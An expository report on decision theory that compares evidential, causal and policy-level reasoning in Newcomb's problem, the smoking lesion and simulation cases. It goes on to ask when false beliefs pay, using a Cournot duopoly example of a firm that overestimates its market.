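# Newcomb-like problems and useful false beliefs: can an agent do better by not reasoning from the truth?

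## Newcomb's problem and three ways of choosing

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it does not know everything that affects the outcome. Accurate beliefs usually help, as when a driver who knows which bridge is closed gets home sooner. In a smaller class of problems, the payoff depends partly on what someone has predicted about the agent, or on what the agent believes, and an agent with a false belief can end up with more money than one whose beliefs fit the evidence. Much of the argument about these problems goes back to Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about two boxes.

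### The two boxes

William Newcomb, a theoretical physicist at the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory, thought of the puzzle, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A predictor with an excellent record has already forecast the choice. She put the million in the opaque box if she forecast one-boxing and left it empty if she forecast two-boxing. She has since gone away, and the agent knows all of this.

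| | She forecast one-boxing | She forecast two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Read down either column and two-boxing pays $1,000 more. Follow the diagonal on which the forecast comes true and one-boxing pays $999,000 more.

Nozick's original version had two opaque boxes and gave no percentage for the predictor's accuracy. *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (Schmidtz and Wright, 2008) points out that the agent had "enormous confidence" in the predictor. Later writers put a number on that confidence, and this report uses the 99% from *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017). Nozick also kept the agent from gaining by randomizing, because the predictor leaves the million-dollar box empty if she foresees that the agent will let a coin toss or some other random event decide.

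People have long disagreed about the answer. Gardner's *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974) gives Nozick's count of the first 148 letters from *Scientific American* readers: 89 favoured taking one box, 37 favoured taking both, and most of the rest thought the set-up impossible. Professional philosophers lean slightly towards taking both. In a 2020 survey cited in the Wikipedia article *Newcomb's problem*, 39.0% took both boxes and 31.2% took one.

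### Credence and expected utility

A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. An agent's credences in a set of possibilities that exclude one another and leave nothing out should sum to 1. The standard rule for changing credences is conditionalisation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* treats as one of the two basic norms of the field. On learning E, the agent drops its credence in everything incompatible with E to 0 and scales up the remainder in proportion. Put as a formula, its new credence in a hypothesis H is its earlier credence in H given E:

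P(H | E) = P(H & E) / P(E)

Suppose an onlooker thinks a player is equally likely to take one box or two. Because the predictor is 99% accurate, her credence that he takes one box and the million is there is 0.495, and her credence that he takes both and the million is there is 0.005. Her initial credence that the opaque box holds the million is therefore 0.5. She then sees him walk out with one box. Her credence that it holds the million rises to 0.99, which is 0.495 divided by her initial credence of 0.5 that he would take one box.

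The expected utility of an act is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. (Dollars stand in for utility throughout, so a second thousand is worth as much as the first.) The difficulty is deciding which probabilities to use when acts and states of the world are related. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who reasons that she will either pass her exam or fail it, and that studying is wasted effort in both cases. She overlooks that studying raises her chance of passing. The probability assigned to passing must therefore depend on whether she studies. Evidential and causal decision theory differ on how such probabilities depend on the act, but they agree in the student's case.

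### What the two theories recommend

Evidential decision theory (EDT) tells the agent to choose the act on condition of which expected utility is highest. Each state S gets the credence that the agent has in S given the act A:

EU(A) = Σ P(S | A) × U(A & S)

For Newcomb's problem this gives:

- one-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- two-boxing: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

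An EDT agent takes one box, and would do so even if the predictor were far less than 99% accurate. The expected payoffs of the two choices are equal at an accuracy of 0.5005, so a predictor barely better than a coin toss would be enough, as many of Gardner's correspondents worked out.

The figures above assume that 99% of one-boxers find the million, which is a stronger assumption than that the predictor is right 99% of the time overall. If 99 people in 100 take both boxes, a predictor who always forecasts two-boxing will be right 99% of the time, yet every one-boxer will get nothing. Schmidtz and Wright credit Isaac Levi with noticing this difference in 1975. People who discuss the problem usually make the stronger assumption.

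Causal decision theory (CDT) tells the agent to choose the act whose causal consequences have the highest expected utility. Nothing the agent does now can alter what is in the box. The same credence, p, that the million is there therefore goes into both sums:

- one-boxing: p × $1,000,000
- two-boxing: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two-boxing wins by $1,000 whatever p is. A CDT agent that expects itself to two-box will put p at about 0.01 and expect to earn $11,000, the same as the EDT figure for two-boxing. The theories differ only in how much the agent would have earned on average by one-boxing. Under CDT it would have earned $10,000, because the box would have been just as likely to be empty, while under EDT it would have earned $990,000.

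The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives a good argument for the causal side, in which a friend has watched the predictor fill the boxes, wants the agent to do well, and can signal which choice is better. She will signal "take both" whether the opaque box is empty or full. The agent therefore knows her advice before she gives it, and it seems perverse to go against the known advice of a better-informed friend. One-boxers answer that people who take one box end up richer. David Lewis replied in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981) that "the riches were reserved for the irrational".

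The causal case for two-boxing depends on the agent being sure that it is the real agent and not a simulation. Suppose the predictor simulates the agent so faithfully that the simulated agent cannot tell itself from the real one. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, calculate the result for an agent with a credence of 0.5 in each possibility. One-boxing causes the predictor to put in the million if the agent is the simulation, and forgoes $1,000 if it is the real agent. Provided the agent cares about the real agent's winnings, causal reasoning alone then favours one-boxing by 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500.

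### Choosing beforehand

Another way of choosing is to ask what the agent would have wanted to commit to at some earlier time. Judgements made before the agent learns which situation it is in are *ex ante*, and those made afterwards are *ex post*. A policy is a rule that assigns an act to every observation the agent might make, and policy-level choice means picking the best whole policy and then following it. In Newcomb's problem there is only one thing to observe, so the only deterministic policies are "one-box" and "two-box". If the predictor is 99% accurate about either, they are worth $990,000 and $11,000. These match the EDT figures because the agent learns nothing between the commitment and the choice. Where it does learn something, the two methods can recommend different acts. The time of the commitment can also matter if policies are ranked causally. As Cooper and colleagues observe,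 if the predictor worked from the agent's DNA at birth, no later commitment could cause a different forecast, so CDT would recommend two-boxing from any standpoint after the birth. They avoid this difficulty by ranking policies in the evidential way. Updateless decision theory, which Demski and Garrabrant (2019) credit to Wei Dai in *Embedded Agency*, turns policy-level choice into a general theory, and functional decision theory recommends one-boxing by related reasoning.

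### The smoking lesion

The smoking lesion problem is a useful comparison if one-boxing looks obviously right. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, smoking is harmless. An arterial lesion makes people love smoking and also gives 99% of those who have it fatal lung cancer. People without the lesion get the cancer 1% of the time. The agent cannot find out whether it has the lesion. It values smoking at $1,000 and avoiding the cancer at $1,000,000.

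Comparing the options requires an assumption about how strongly smoking indicates the lesion. Suppose the agent's credence in having the lesion is 0.9 given that it smokes and 0.1 given that it refrains. Its credence in escaping cancer is then 0.108 if it smokes and 0.892 if it does not. EDT values smoking at $109,000 and refraining at $892,000, so the agent gives up a harmless pleasure to avoid evidence that it has the lesion. CDT uses the same credence in the lesion for both options, so it values smoking $1,000 more than refraining. Nearly everyone finds CDT's answer more intuitive here. Nozick described a case with the same structure, in which a man gives up the academic career he would prefer because scholarly leanings run in families with a deadly gene, and called that reasoning "perfectly wild".

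In both problems, something the agent cannot cause correlates with how it chooses, which is the definition of a Newcomb-like problem. The source of the correlation differs, because the predictor in the two-box case responds to a model of the agent's reasoning and a lesion does not. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the difference by offering a CDT agent two binding commitments, one to take a single box, in force before the predictor makes her forecast, and one to refrain from smoking, in force before any cancer spreads. The agent accepts the first because it makes the million far more likely. It rejects the second, which would cost $1,000 and save nobody. This seems right, but it shows a difference between the two cases only before the forecast is made. A causal decision theorist can accept the first commitment and still hold that, for someone who never had the chance to make it, the contents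 of the boxes are now as far beyond their control as the lesion is.

Defenders of EDT reply with the "tickle defence". If the lesion works by producing a craving, then an agent that notices the craving already has the evidence, and smoking adds none. Its credence in cancer is the same whether it smokes or not, so EDT lets it smoke. The philosopher Ellery Eells extended the idea to Newcomb's problem, arguing that an agent that knows its own beliefs and desires already knows the evidence the predictor used, and should therefore two-box even under EDT. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the argument weakens if the predictor knows more about how the agent decides than the agent does. The EDT figures in this section rest on the assumption that the choice still gives the agent new evidence.

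### Three things that are easy to confuse

An agent is truth-seeking, in the sense used here, if its credences follow its evidence and it chooses by its current credences. Both the EDT agent and the CDT agent are truth-seeking. They have read the same rules and believe the same things about the predictor, yet the EDT agent usually leaves with a million dollars and the CDT agent with a thousand. So believing the truth does not by itself explain why the CDT agent gets less money.

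Now suppose that an observer sees someone leave the $1,000 on the table. There are several quite different things that might be going on.

The agent might be a CDT agent that has misread the rules and falsely believes the predictor fills the box after the choice. Given that belief, one-boxing follows from good causal reasoning, and the agent gets the million. This belief is outright false, but a credence can also be false in a looser sense, when it departs from the objective chance or from what the evidence supports.

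An agent might also have no false beliefs but ignore something it knows. Suppose the friend from the earlier argument tells the agent that the million is in the box. A truth-seeking agent then takes both boxes, whether it follows EDT or CDT, because its choice is no longer evidence about the contents. Schmidtz and Wright, who would one-box if unsure of the causal structure, say they would take both if the opaque box became transparent. But an agent that picked its policy beforehand might have reasoned that a good predictor would also foresee the friend's tip, and would fill the box only for someone who leaves the thousand even after hearing it. That agent fully believes the tip but does not use it to rank its options.

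An agent can also have a disposition to act against its present interest. Suppose it trained itself years ago to one-box. When it faces the boxes, it believes only truths, takes all of them into account and concludes that taking both boxes would bring it $1,000 more, but it still takes only one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, causal decision theory may allow that it is rational to cultivate this disposition even though one-boxing itself is irrational.

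These agents are easy to confuse because a predictor who cares only about the final act rewards them all alike. But if each is offered an even-money side bet on whether the predictor filled the box before the choice, the agent with the false belief bets the wrong way and loses, while the other two bet correctly. The same false belief can affect any other decision that agent makes.

A false belief can make an agent richer in two ways. The gain may come from the act that the belief leads to, in which case an agent with true beliefs might have earned as much by choosing a policy in advance and keeping to it. Or it may come from the belief itself, because someone can see it or because holding it changes the facts. The rest of this report examines how far an agent with true beliefs can match these gains by choosing policies, and what drawbacks choosing that way has.

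## False beliefs that pay by changing the choice

### What a belief is worth

A driver who wrongly thinks a bridge is closed takes a longer road, and the length of the detour measures what the mistake costs. The same kind of subtraction can show a gain. The value of a belief is the agent's true expected payoff when it holds that belief, minus its true expected payoff when it holds the accurate one instead. "True" means that the probabilities in both sums describe the problem as it really is, whatever the agent thinks. An online essay, *In Defence of False Beliefs*, calls a closely related quantity "decision value" and points out that it is zero when a belief makes no difference to what the agent does. (The comfort a belief brings is a separate benefit and does not enter the sum.)

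In most problems, no false belief can have a positive value. Suppose the payoff depends only on the act and the state of the world, and the agent always picks the act that looks best by its own credences. Accurate credences then lead it to the act with the highest true expected payoff, and no other credences can lead it to a better one. So if a false belief raises the expected payoff by changing the choice, it must be making up for something else that was leading the agent away from the best act.

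A false belief can help by offsetting another mistake. Suppose a venture costs $100 to enter and has an even chance of paying $300, for an average gain of $50. A timid investor who puts the chance at 0.3 expects only $90 back and stays out. If she also wrongly thinks the prize is $400, she expects $120 and enters. Her second error gains her $50 on average, but only because she made the first. In Newcomb's problem, the agent may have every fact right and still miss the million because of its decision rule, whether or not that rule needs correcting.

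### One chance in a thousand

Take a CDT agent that has the wrong idea about what causes what. It has credence q that its choice fixes the prediction, perhaps because it suspects the predictor of slipping the money in or out at the last moment. The rest of its credence goes to the truth, which is that nothing it does now can alter the contents. Let p be its credence, in that case, that the million is there. Its sums are:

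- one-boxing: q × $1,000,000 + (1 − q) × p × $1,000,000
- two-boxing: q × $1,000 + (1 − q) × (p × $1,000,000 + $1,000)

The terms containing p cancel, so the expected payoff of one-boxing exceeds that of two-boxing by q × $1,000,000 − $1,000. The agent therefore takes one box whenever q is above 0.001. If it thinks this influence works only 99% of the time, the threshold rises slightly, to 1/980.

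Against a predictor who is 99% accurate, one-boxers earn $979,000 more on average than two-boxers, so the mistaken credence is worth that much. At 70% accuracy, it would still be worth $399,000.

A sensible person could easily put the chance of trickery above the threshold of one in a thousand. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, excludes such doubts by stipulating that participants have such strong evidence about the set-up that they ignore the possibility of being wrong. A credence above 0.001 is then higher than the evidence supports, and so is false in the looser sense. Without that stipulation, a CDT agent might take one box out of ordinary caution.

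The $979,000 also depends on the forecast reflecting the belief. If someone planted the belief after the predictor had left, and she had not foreseen it, the agent would lose $1,000 and gain nothing. The same can happen with a predictor Neal describes, who sorts people into categories by traits such as age and education and looks up how often each category takes one box. If she reaches 70% accuracy this way, one-boxers average $700,000 and two-boxers $301,000. But a person who picks up the causal mistake by chance and stays in the same categories gets the same forecast as before, and so ends up with $1,000 less.

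In Neal's "impersonal" version of the problem, the predictor makes one forecast for everybody. It fills every opaque box if most people would take one box, and otherwise leaves them all empty. Two-boxers always end up $1,000 richer than one-boxers, so the mistaken belief costs each person who holds it $1,000. But if the belief spread enough to make one-boxers the majority, everyone would get the million, and the minority without it would get an extra $1,000.

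### The same belief and the lesion

An agent that believes its choices may influence whatever they correlate with will apply that belief to other problems too. If its choice in the smoking lesion problem determined whether it had the lesion, smoking would be worth $11,000 and refraining $990,000, the same figures as in Newcomb's problem. A CDT agent with a credence above 1/980 that its choice has this influence therefore refrains, giving up $1,000 worth of pleasure without lowering its risk of cancer.

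Whether the general belief helps depends on which problems the agent meets. The gain from one predictor problem offsets the loss from 979 lesion problems, so the agent gains overall if more than one in 980 of these problems involves a predictor. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that the agent who does best across the two problems takes one box and also smokes. A narrower false belief, that this predictor fills the box after the choice, would lead an agent to do both.

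Experience may not correct either belief. *Unintended Consequences* (2026), a paper on how agents revise their causal beliefs, models an agent who does what is best according to her current beliefs and then observes part of the result. She is in a "steady state" if those beliefs can explain what she observes. In one of the paper's examples, the agent keeps a false belief forever because the evidence from her own act fits it perfectly.

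The one-boxer with the causal mistake is in much the same position. It finds the million 99 times in 100, as it expected. If it sometimes took both boxes, it would usually find the opaque one empty, which it also expected. To discover its error, it would need to make a choice the predictor could not have foreseen, such as one dictated by a stranger after the predictor had left. The smoker who quit would need something like the trial in one of Neal's stories, where researchers randomly assign people to smoke or abstain and find no difference in cancer rates.

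### Choosing to be wrong

Yudkowsky has a well-known objection to plans for an agent to give itself the narrow belief on purpose, and he discusses it under George Orwell's word "doublethink". To choose a useful error, the agent must already know how the predictor works, which act brings in the money, and that the belief it wants to adopt is false. It cannot then simply stop knowing these things. If it adopts an error without working them out, it cannot tell whether it is getting the belief that earns $979,000 or the one that makes it give up smoking for nothing. Some commenters on *In Defence of False Beliefs* raise this objection against the essay, and one thinks it settles the matter.

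This is a good objection to a deliberate plan, but it does not show that self-deception is impossible. People often decide whether information is worth paying for before they know what it is, and they could similarly judge that an error they have not examined would probably help. Yudkowsky's own follow-up, *Don’t Believe You’ll Self-Deceive*, advises readers to expect any attempt to deceive themselves to fail, because expecting failure helps to cause it. He calls this "a wise precaution", which would be unnecessary if self-deception could not happen.

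Another person or process can also select the agent's beliefs. As another commenter on the essay suggests, natural selection may have given people socially useful biases without anyone comparing them with the truth. Training that rewards results could produce useful biases in an artificial agent in the same way, and a designer who knows the truth could keep it from the agent.

This reply explains how a useful false belief could arise but gives no reason to prefer one. A designer who can install a belief can probably install a habit of one-boxing instead, and an agent with that habit would still win an even-money bet on when the predictor filled the box. Selection and training also fit beliefs to past problems, so a belief that arose from dealing with predictors will keep costing the agent $1,000 each time it faces a lesion problem.

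### Could the agent be the simulation?

The helpful belief may not have to be false. Scott Aaronson argues in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) that to forecast a particular person's choice reliably, a predictor would need a simulation so detailed that it amounted to another copy of that person. Someone facing the boxes could not then rule out being the copy, whose choice has an ordinary causal effect on what the predictor does.

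With a credence of 0.5 in being the simulation, CDT favours one-boxing by $499,500. For any credence s, the advantage is s × $1,000,000 − (1 − s) × $1,000, which is positive when s is above 1/1001, almost exactly the threshold for the mistaken causal belief. But the simulation credence can be accurate. If there is one real agent and one simulated agent, and both have the same evidence, 0.5 is a reasonable credence for each.

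Neal works through this case and finds that under EDT, the advantage of one-boxing is $999,000 times the predictor's accuracy. When the accuracy is close to 1, this is about twice the CDT figure of $499,500, because EDT also counts the choice as evidence of what the other copy does, while CDT counts only the effect of a single choice. But both copies choose, and if both take one box, the total gain is 2 × $499,500, or $999,000.

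Treating the copies as one agent with one choice would be a mistake. Neal imagines a predictor who runs three simulations and predicts the majority choice, where each copy can choose at random. The best plan is for each copy to take one box with a probability of about 0.99983. This earns eight cents more on average than always taking one box, because a copy that occasionally takes both boxes gains an extra $1,000 if it is the real one and rarely changes the majority if it is a simulation.

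A CDT agent that would not care about the real agent's winnings if it were the simulation should choose as though it were real and take both boxes. Neal doubts that such indifference makes sense, because people change from minute to minute and still care what happens to their future selves, and a copy with nearly identical thoughts seems no more remote. That is a fair point, but an indifferent agent would not be mistaken about the facts.

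### A predictor who simulates only sometimes

Cooper and colleagues ask whether this approach extends to Newcomb-like problems in general. They begin with a predictor who is 75% accurate and might work by tossing a coin. On heads she fills the box at random, and on tails she simulates the agent and fills the box only if the simulation takes one box. A one-boxer then finds the million with probability ½ × ½ + ½ × 1 = 0.75, and a two-boxer with probability 0.25.

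Deciding how confident the agent should be that it is the simulation is a problem of the same form as Sleeping Beauty, in which a coin toss decides whether a person wakes once or twice, with no memory of any earlier waking. "Halfers" say that the agent has learned nothing about the coin, because it was bound to face the boxes whichever way the coin fell. Its credence in tails stays at ½, split equally between being the real agent and being the simulation, so its credence in being the simulation is ¼. "Thirders" count how many agents of each kind can be expected to exist. Real agents after heads, real agents after tails and simulated agents after tails are equally common, so each possibility gets ⅓.

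With $1,000 in the transparent box, both methods lead a CDT agent to take one box. If that sum is larger, they lead to different choices. The table gives the expected advantage of one-boxing for two sums, first for someone choosing a policy beforehand and then for CDT with each kind of credence.

| Sure sum | Policy chosen beforehand | CDT with thirding | CDT with halfing |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $499,000 | $332,667 | $249,250 |
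| $400,000 | $100,000 | $66,667 | −$50,000 |

The thirding figure is always two-thirds of the beforehand figure, so the same act comes out better on both. Judged by the beforehand figure, halfing leads to the worse act for any sure sum between about $333,000 and $500,000. This is why Cooper and colleagues build on thirding.

### Dependants and twins

Cooper and colleagues cover problems with no obvious simulation by using the idea of a dependant, which is any part of the world whose behaviour the agent believes varies with its own policy, such as a predictor or a twin. The agent picks a policy, which assigns a probability to each act, and a "dependence function" turns that into a policy for each dependant. The problem then moves through a series of states. In each one, a dependant chooses an act at random, using the probabilities in its policy, and that act helps determine the next state,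 until a final state gives the payoff. The real agent is also a dependant, and any dependant that always follows the agent's policy is in effect a copy of it.

Their main example is a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate. The players are Dorothea and her twin Theodora, who reason very similarly. Theodora faces the choice twice, with a drug that wipes out her memory in between, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea gets 3 if both cooperate, 2 if both defect, 5 if she alone defects and 0 if she alone cooperates. She thinks that if she cooperates with probability p, then each time Theodora wakes she will cooperate with probability

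F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³

The formula describes exactly what would happen if Theodora ran three simulations of Dorothea at each waking, copied the majority with probability 5/6 and did the opposite with probability 1/6. Two wakings make six simulations, so by thirding, Dorothea's credence is 1/7 that she is really herself and 6/7 that she is one of the simulations.

She can now reason causally. If she is herself, cooperating costs her 2. If she is a simulation, cooperating makes a difference only when the other two simulations disagree, which has a probability of 2p(1 − p). In that case it raises the chance that Theodora cooperates at that waking by 2/3. This helps only if Theodora also cooperates at the other waking, which has a probability of F(p), and it is then worth 3 to Dorothea. Altogether, the advantage of cooperating is

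(6/7) × 4p(1 − p) × F(p) − (1/7) × 2

Cooper and colleagues count a policy as one that CDT allows if it is ratifiable, meaning that an agent who expects to follow it sees no gain in doing anything else. Three policies pass:

| Dorothea's probability of cooperating | Her expected payoff beforehand |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.08 |
| about 0.36 | 1.68 |
| about 0.88 | 2.19 |

The third policy is the best possible, and the second is the worst. Always cooperating is not on the list because, if all the other simulations are sure to cooperate, a single defection cannot change the majority.

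The general theorem explains this odd mixture. With these credences, CDT allows a policy exactly when no small shift towards any one act would raise its expected payoff, judged beforehand, roughly in proportion to the size of the shift. The best policy always passes this test, since otherwise a small shift would improve on it. The worst policy can also pass, because the payoff curve is level at a minimum as well as at a maximum. Always defecting passes because Theodora hardly responds to small changes when p is near zero. So the modified credences allow Dorothea to choose the best policy but don't require her to.

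The theorem requires the dependence functions to be differentiable, which rules out jumps and sharp corners. If they are only continuous, a weaker result holds. There is a series of ever closer simulation models in which some of the policies CDT allows approach the best one. Both results also require the dependants to randomise independently each time they act.

With jumps the approach can fail. Cooper and colleagues prove that there is a problem whose only optimal policy CDT rejects, whatever the agent's credences about where it is, provided those credences meet two modest conditions. They must be "faithful", so that the agent takes seriously the possibility of being any exact copy of itself that might exist, and expects its act to make the copy's matching act more likely. And they must not be "fanciful", which would mean giving some credence to being in a situation that has no chance of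 arising. Predictors with jumps are not especially exotic. Nozick's own predictor leaves the box empty for anyone who randomises, so the smallest chance of two-boxing takes the agent from a full box to an empty one. (The theorem does not show that his problem is one of those where the approach fails.)

### Do the credences come from the evidence?

Cooper and colleagues openly look for beliefs that would justify good policies, which invites the suspicion that they pick the answer first and then find credences to support it. But they don't allow the credences to depend on the payoffs, so an agent cannot become more confident that it is a simulation just because one-boxing pays more. In the table for the 75% predictor, the thirder's credence is ⅓ in both rows. Their most general method is also faithful and never fanciful.

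The credences are not unique, which is a problem. If a perfect predictor runs one simulation, the agent's credence in being real is ½. The predictor's behaviour would look the same if it ran a second simulation and ignored the result, but the credence would then be ⅓. CDT recommends one-boxing in both cases.

A second version of the twin problem shows the same thing more dramatically. A drug makes Dorothea choose at random a fifth of the time, and Theodora cooperates at each waking with probability √(0.8p + 0.1). No finite number of simulations reproduces a square root exactly, so Cooper and colleagues offer several workarounds. One uses a single simulation at each waking, chosen to match how Theodora responds to small changes in the policy, and gives Dorothea a credence of ⅓ in being herself. Another approximates the square root with many simulations, and with 1,000 at each waking the credence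 is 1/2001. Both methods support cooperating for certain, which is the best policy. But Dorothea has seen nothing that could move her credence from ⅓ to almost zero, so these numbers look much more like weights in a calculation than degrees of belief.

None of this counts against the simulation argument when there is real evidence of a simulation. Neal thinks that near-perfect forecasts of human choices would require one. If so, a predictor's record is evidence of a simulation. Human brains may be too sensitive to copy that well, but a program on an ordinary digital computer could be duplicated exactly. Neal leaves open whether the right choice for such a program is the same as for a person. The agent does not need to be confident, since a credence of 1/1001 is enough.

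A less accurate predictor provides no such evidence. Neal imagines a town of Norwegians and Italians where the predictor is right 80% of the time, perhaps by using church membership lists, library records or bowling scores. Cooper and colleagues suggest that even without a literal simulation, an agent could identify with anything that is sure to act as it does. But a church membership list does not deliberate about boxes, so it is hard to see how an agent could identify with one. A CDT agent in that town has no reason to think its choice affects the forecast, so it takes both boxes.

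The smoking lesion is a harder test. The definition of a dependant does not specify why something varies with the agent's policy, so a lesion can qualify. Suppose, as before, that the agent's credence in having the lesion is 0.9 if it smokes and 0.1 if it refrains. This fits a model in which the lesion "copies" the agent 80% of the time and is otherwise settled by a coin toss. Thirding then gives the agent a credence of 4/9 that it is the simulation inside its own lesion. With these modified credences, CDT favours refraining by $435,000, which is the mistake it was supposed to avoid.

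An agent can avoid this by suspecting that it is being simulated only when it faces something that might plausibly run simulations. It then smokes, and it takes one box from a predictor who might be simulating it, without holding a false belief. But against the predictor who uses church membership lists, it still takes both boxes and usually finds the opaque one empty.

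## False beliefs that others can see

In the cases so far, a false belief helped the agent by changing what the agent did. It can also help because someone else notices it and acts differently. The earlier argument that accurate beliefs always lead to the best act rests on the assumption that the payoff depends only on the act and the state of the world. That assumption fails when a rival responds to the agent's beliefs, because those beliefs then also affect the payoff through the rival's choice.

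### A firm that overestimates its market

Two firms sell the same product, and each decides how many units to make without seeing the other's decision. Economists call this a Cournot duopoly. In this example, production costs nothing, and if the firms make q1 and q2 units, the price in dollars is 12 − q1 − q2. Firm 1 earns q1 × (12 − q1 − q2), so its best output is (12 − q2)/2, and firm 2's is (12 − q1)/2. Both firms choose their best output only if each makes 4 units. The price is then $4 and each earns $16.

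Suppose firm 1 wrongly believes that the price will be 15 − q1 − q2. Each firm knows what the other believes and thinks the other is wrong. Firm 1 now aims to produce (15 − q2)/2, while firm 2 still follows its old rule. The only outputs that fit both rules are 6 for firm 1 and 3 for firm 2. Firm 1 earns $18, $2 more than it would with an accurate belief.

| | Firm 1 makes | Firm 2 makes | Price | Firm 1 earns | Firm 2 earns |
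|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both firms are accurate | 4 | 4 | $4 | $16 | $16 |
| Firm 1 believes 15 and firm 2 knows it | 6 | 3 | $3 | $18 | $9 |
| Firm 1 believes 15, firm 2 does not know, and firm 1 expects 4 from it | 5.5 | 4 | $2.50 | $13.75 | $10 |
| Both believe 15 and both know it | 5 | 5 | $2 | $10 | $10 |

If firm 2 had stayed at 4 units, making 6 would have earned firm 1 only $12, which is $4 less than it earns with accurate beliefs. But firm 2 cuts its output to 3, which raises the price by $1 on all 6 of firm 1's units and more than makes up the loss. When the error is hidden, firm 2 doesn't cut its output, and firm 1 ends up $2.25 worse off than if it had been accurate.

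Firm 1's profit also depends on the size of its error. If firm 1 overestimates the 12 by t and firm 2 knows this, firm 1 earns 16 + (4/3)t − (2/9)t². This is highest at t = 3 and falls back to $16 at t = 6. With a larger error, firm 1 produces so much that the lower price leaves it with less than $16, even though firm 2 cuts its output.

The last row of the table shows that two firms with the visible error each earn $6 less than two accurate ones. Yet each firm does better with the error whatever the other believes, earning $18 rather than $16 if the other is accurate and $10 rather than $9 if it is not. Kyle and Wang (1997), in *Speculation Duopoly with Agreement to Disagree*, find the same pattern in a model of two traders with private information about an asset. An overconfident trader, who overestimates how precise his information is, can earn more than a rational opponent and more than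 he would if he were rational. For some values of the model's parameters, two investment funds face a Prisoner's Dilemma in which both hire overconfident managers.

### How the rival finds out

Firm 2 can adjust to firm 1's false belief without knowing what it is. Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *The dynamic evolution of preferences*, point out that firms can settle into the same outputs as when the belief is visible if each responds to the other's last output over several rounds. In the hidden case above, firm 2 sees 5.5 units in the first round and cuts its own output to 3.25 in the second. If firm 1 makes 5.5 again, it earns about $17.88.

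Repetition also gives firm 1 evidence against its belief, since it expected a price of $5.50 in the first round and got $2.50. For the error to stay profitable, firm 2 has to learn about firm 1 faster than firm 1 learns about its own market. Heifetz and his co-authors suggest that this kind of advantage may help explain why people cling to beliefs despite contrary evidence. That is possible, but the error is much easier to detect here than in Newcomb's problem, where a one-boxer who is mistaken about cause and effect finds the million about as often as it expected.

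### Doing the same with true beliefs

A firm with accurate beliefs can also earn the $18. If it commits to making 6 units and firm 2 knows this, firm 2's best output is again 3. No other commitment does better, since a firm committed to q units earns q × (6 − q/2), which is highest at q = 6. The gain therefore comes from the visible commitment, and the false belief is only one way of making it.

The belief does make firm 1's plan to produce 6 units credible. Once firm 2 has settled on 3 units, an accurate firm would rather make 4.5 than 6, because it would earn more, $20.25. If firm 2 expects firm 1 to scale back in this way, it will not cut its output to 3 in the first place. A firm that sincerely believes the market is bigger has no such incentive to scale back. An accurate firm needs something else to hold it to its plan, such as a contract, a factory it has already built or a reputation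 for keeping its word.

A firm could also change its manager's goal. Suppose the 12 in the example comes from subtracting a cost of $3 a unit from a price of 15 − q1 − q2. If the owner tells the manager to maximise revenue, the manager ignores the cost and makes (15 − q2)/2 units, exactly as the mistaken firm did, but nobody believes anything false. *Beyond Myopic Best Response (in Cournot Competition)* (Fiat, Koutsoupias and colleagues, 2011) studies firms that choose between maximising profit and maximising revenue.

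Even spite would work, because a firm that wants to maximise the difference between its profit and its rival's will make 6 units whatever the rival does. A selfish rival with accurate beliefs then cuts its output to 3, and the spiteful firm earns $18.

The false belief can lose firm 1 money in ways that these substitutes avoid. Firm 1 expects to sell its 6 units at $6 each, so it would pay up to $36 for a licence to stay in a market that is really worth $18 to it. If firm 2 closed down, firm 1 would make 7.5 units and earn $33.75, instead of the $36 it could earn by making 6. A firm with accurate beliefs could write an exception for that case into its commitment.

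### When the rival does not yield

All of this depends on firm 2 cutting its output in response. If firm 2 makes 4 units regardless, a firm 1 that believes 15 makes 5.5 and earns $13.75, as it did when its error was hidden, while a firm 1 committed to 6 earns only $12. Once firm 1 has committed to 6, refusing to cut output costs firm 2 only $1, since it earns $8 instead of $9. If firm 1 knows beforehand that firm 2 will always make 4, it should make 4 too, and each firm then earns $16. Each firm therefore has an interest in being the first to commit to an output it can't change.

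The difference between an error and a fixed commitment becomes clear when both sides have one. The table gives the earnings of the firm named on the left.

| | Against an accurate rival | Against a rival that visibly believes 15 | Against a rival committed to 6 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | $16 | $9 | $9 |
| Visibly believes 15 | $18 | $10 | $6.75 |
| Visibly committed to 6 units | $18 | $9 | $0 |

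Two firms that have each committed to 6 units drive the price to zero. Two firms with the false belief still earn $10 each, because each cuts back when it expects its rival to make more. But in this game a firm with true beliefs can match the mistaken firm's results in every column by adopting the rule "make (15 − q2)/2 units", provided its rival knows it will keep to the rule.

### Would selection favour the error?

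A firm is unlikely to choose a false belief about its own market, for the same reasons that deliberate self-deception is difficult. Heifetz and his colleagues ask whether competition could spread such a belief anyway. In their model, individuals with different degrees of optimism meet in pairs. Each acts on its own perception but receives the real payoff. Those with higher average payoffs become more common, whether by having more offspring, attracting more imitators or taking part in more of the encounters.

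The payoff to each individual is (α − b × the other's action − its own action) × its own action, where α is the number that optimists overestimate and b measures how far one side's action hurts the other. Heifetz and colleagues prove that for any b between −1 and 1, the population converges on a single error:

b²α / (4 + 2b − b²)

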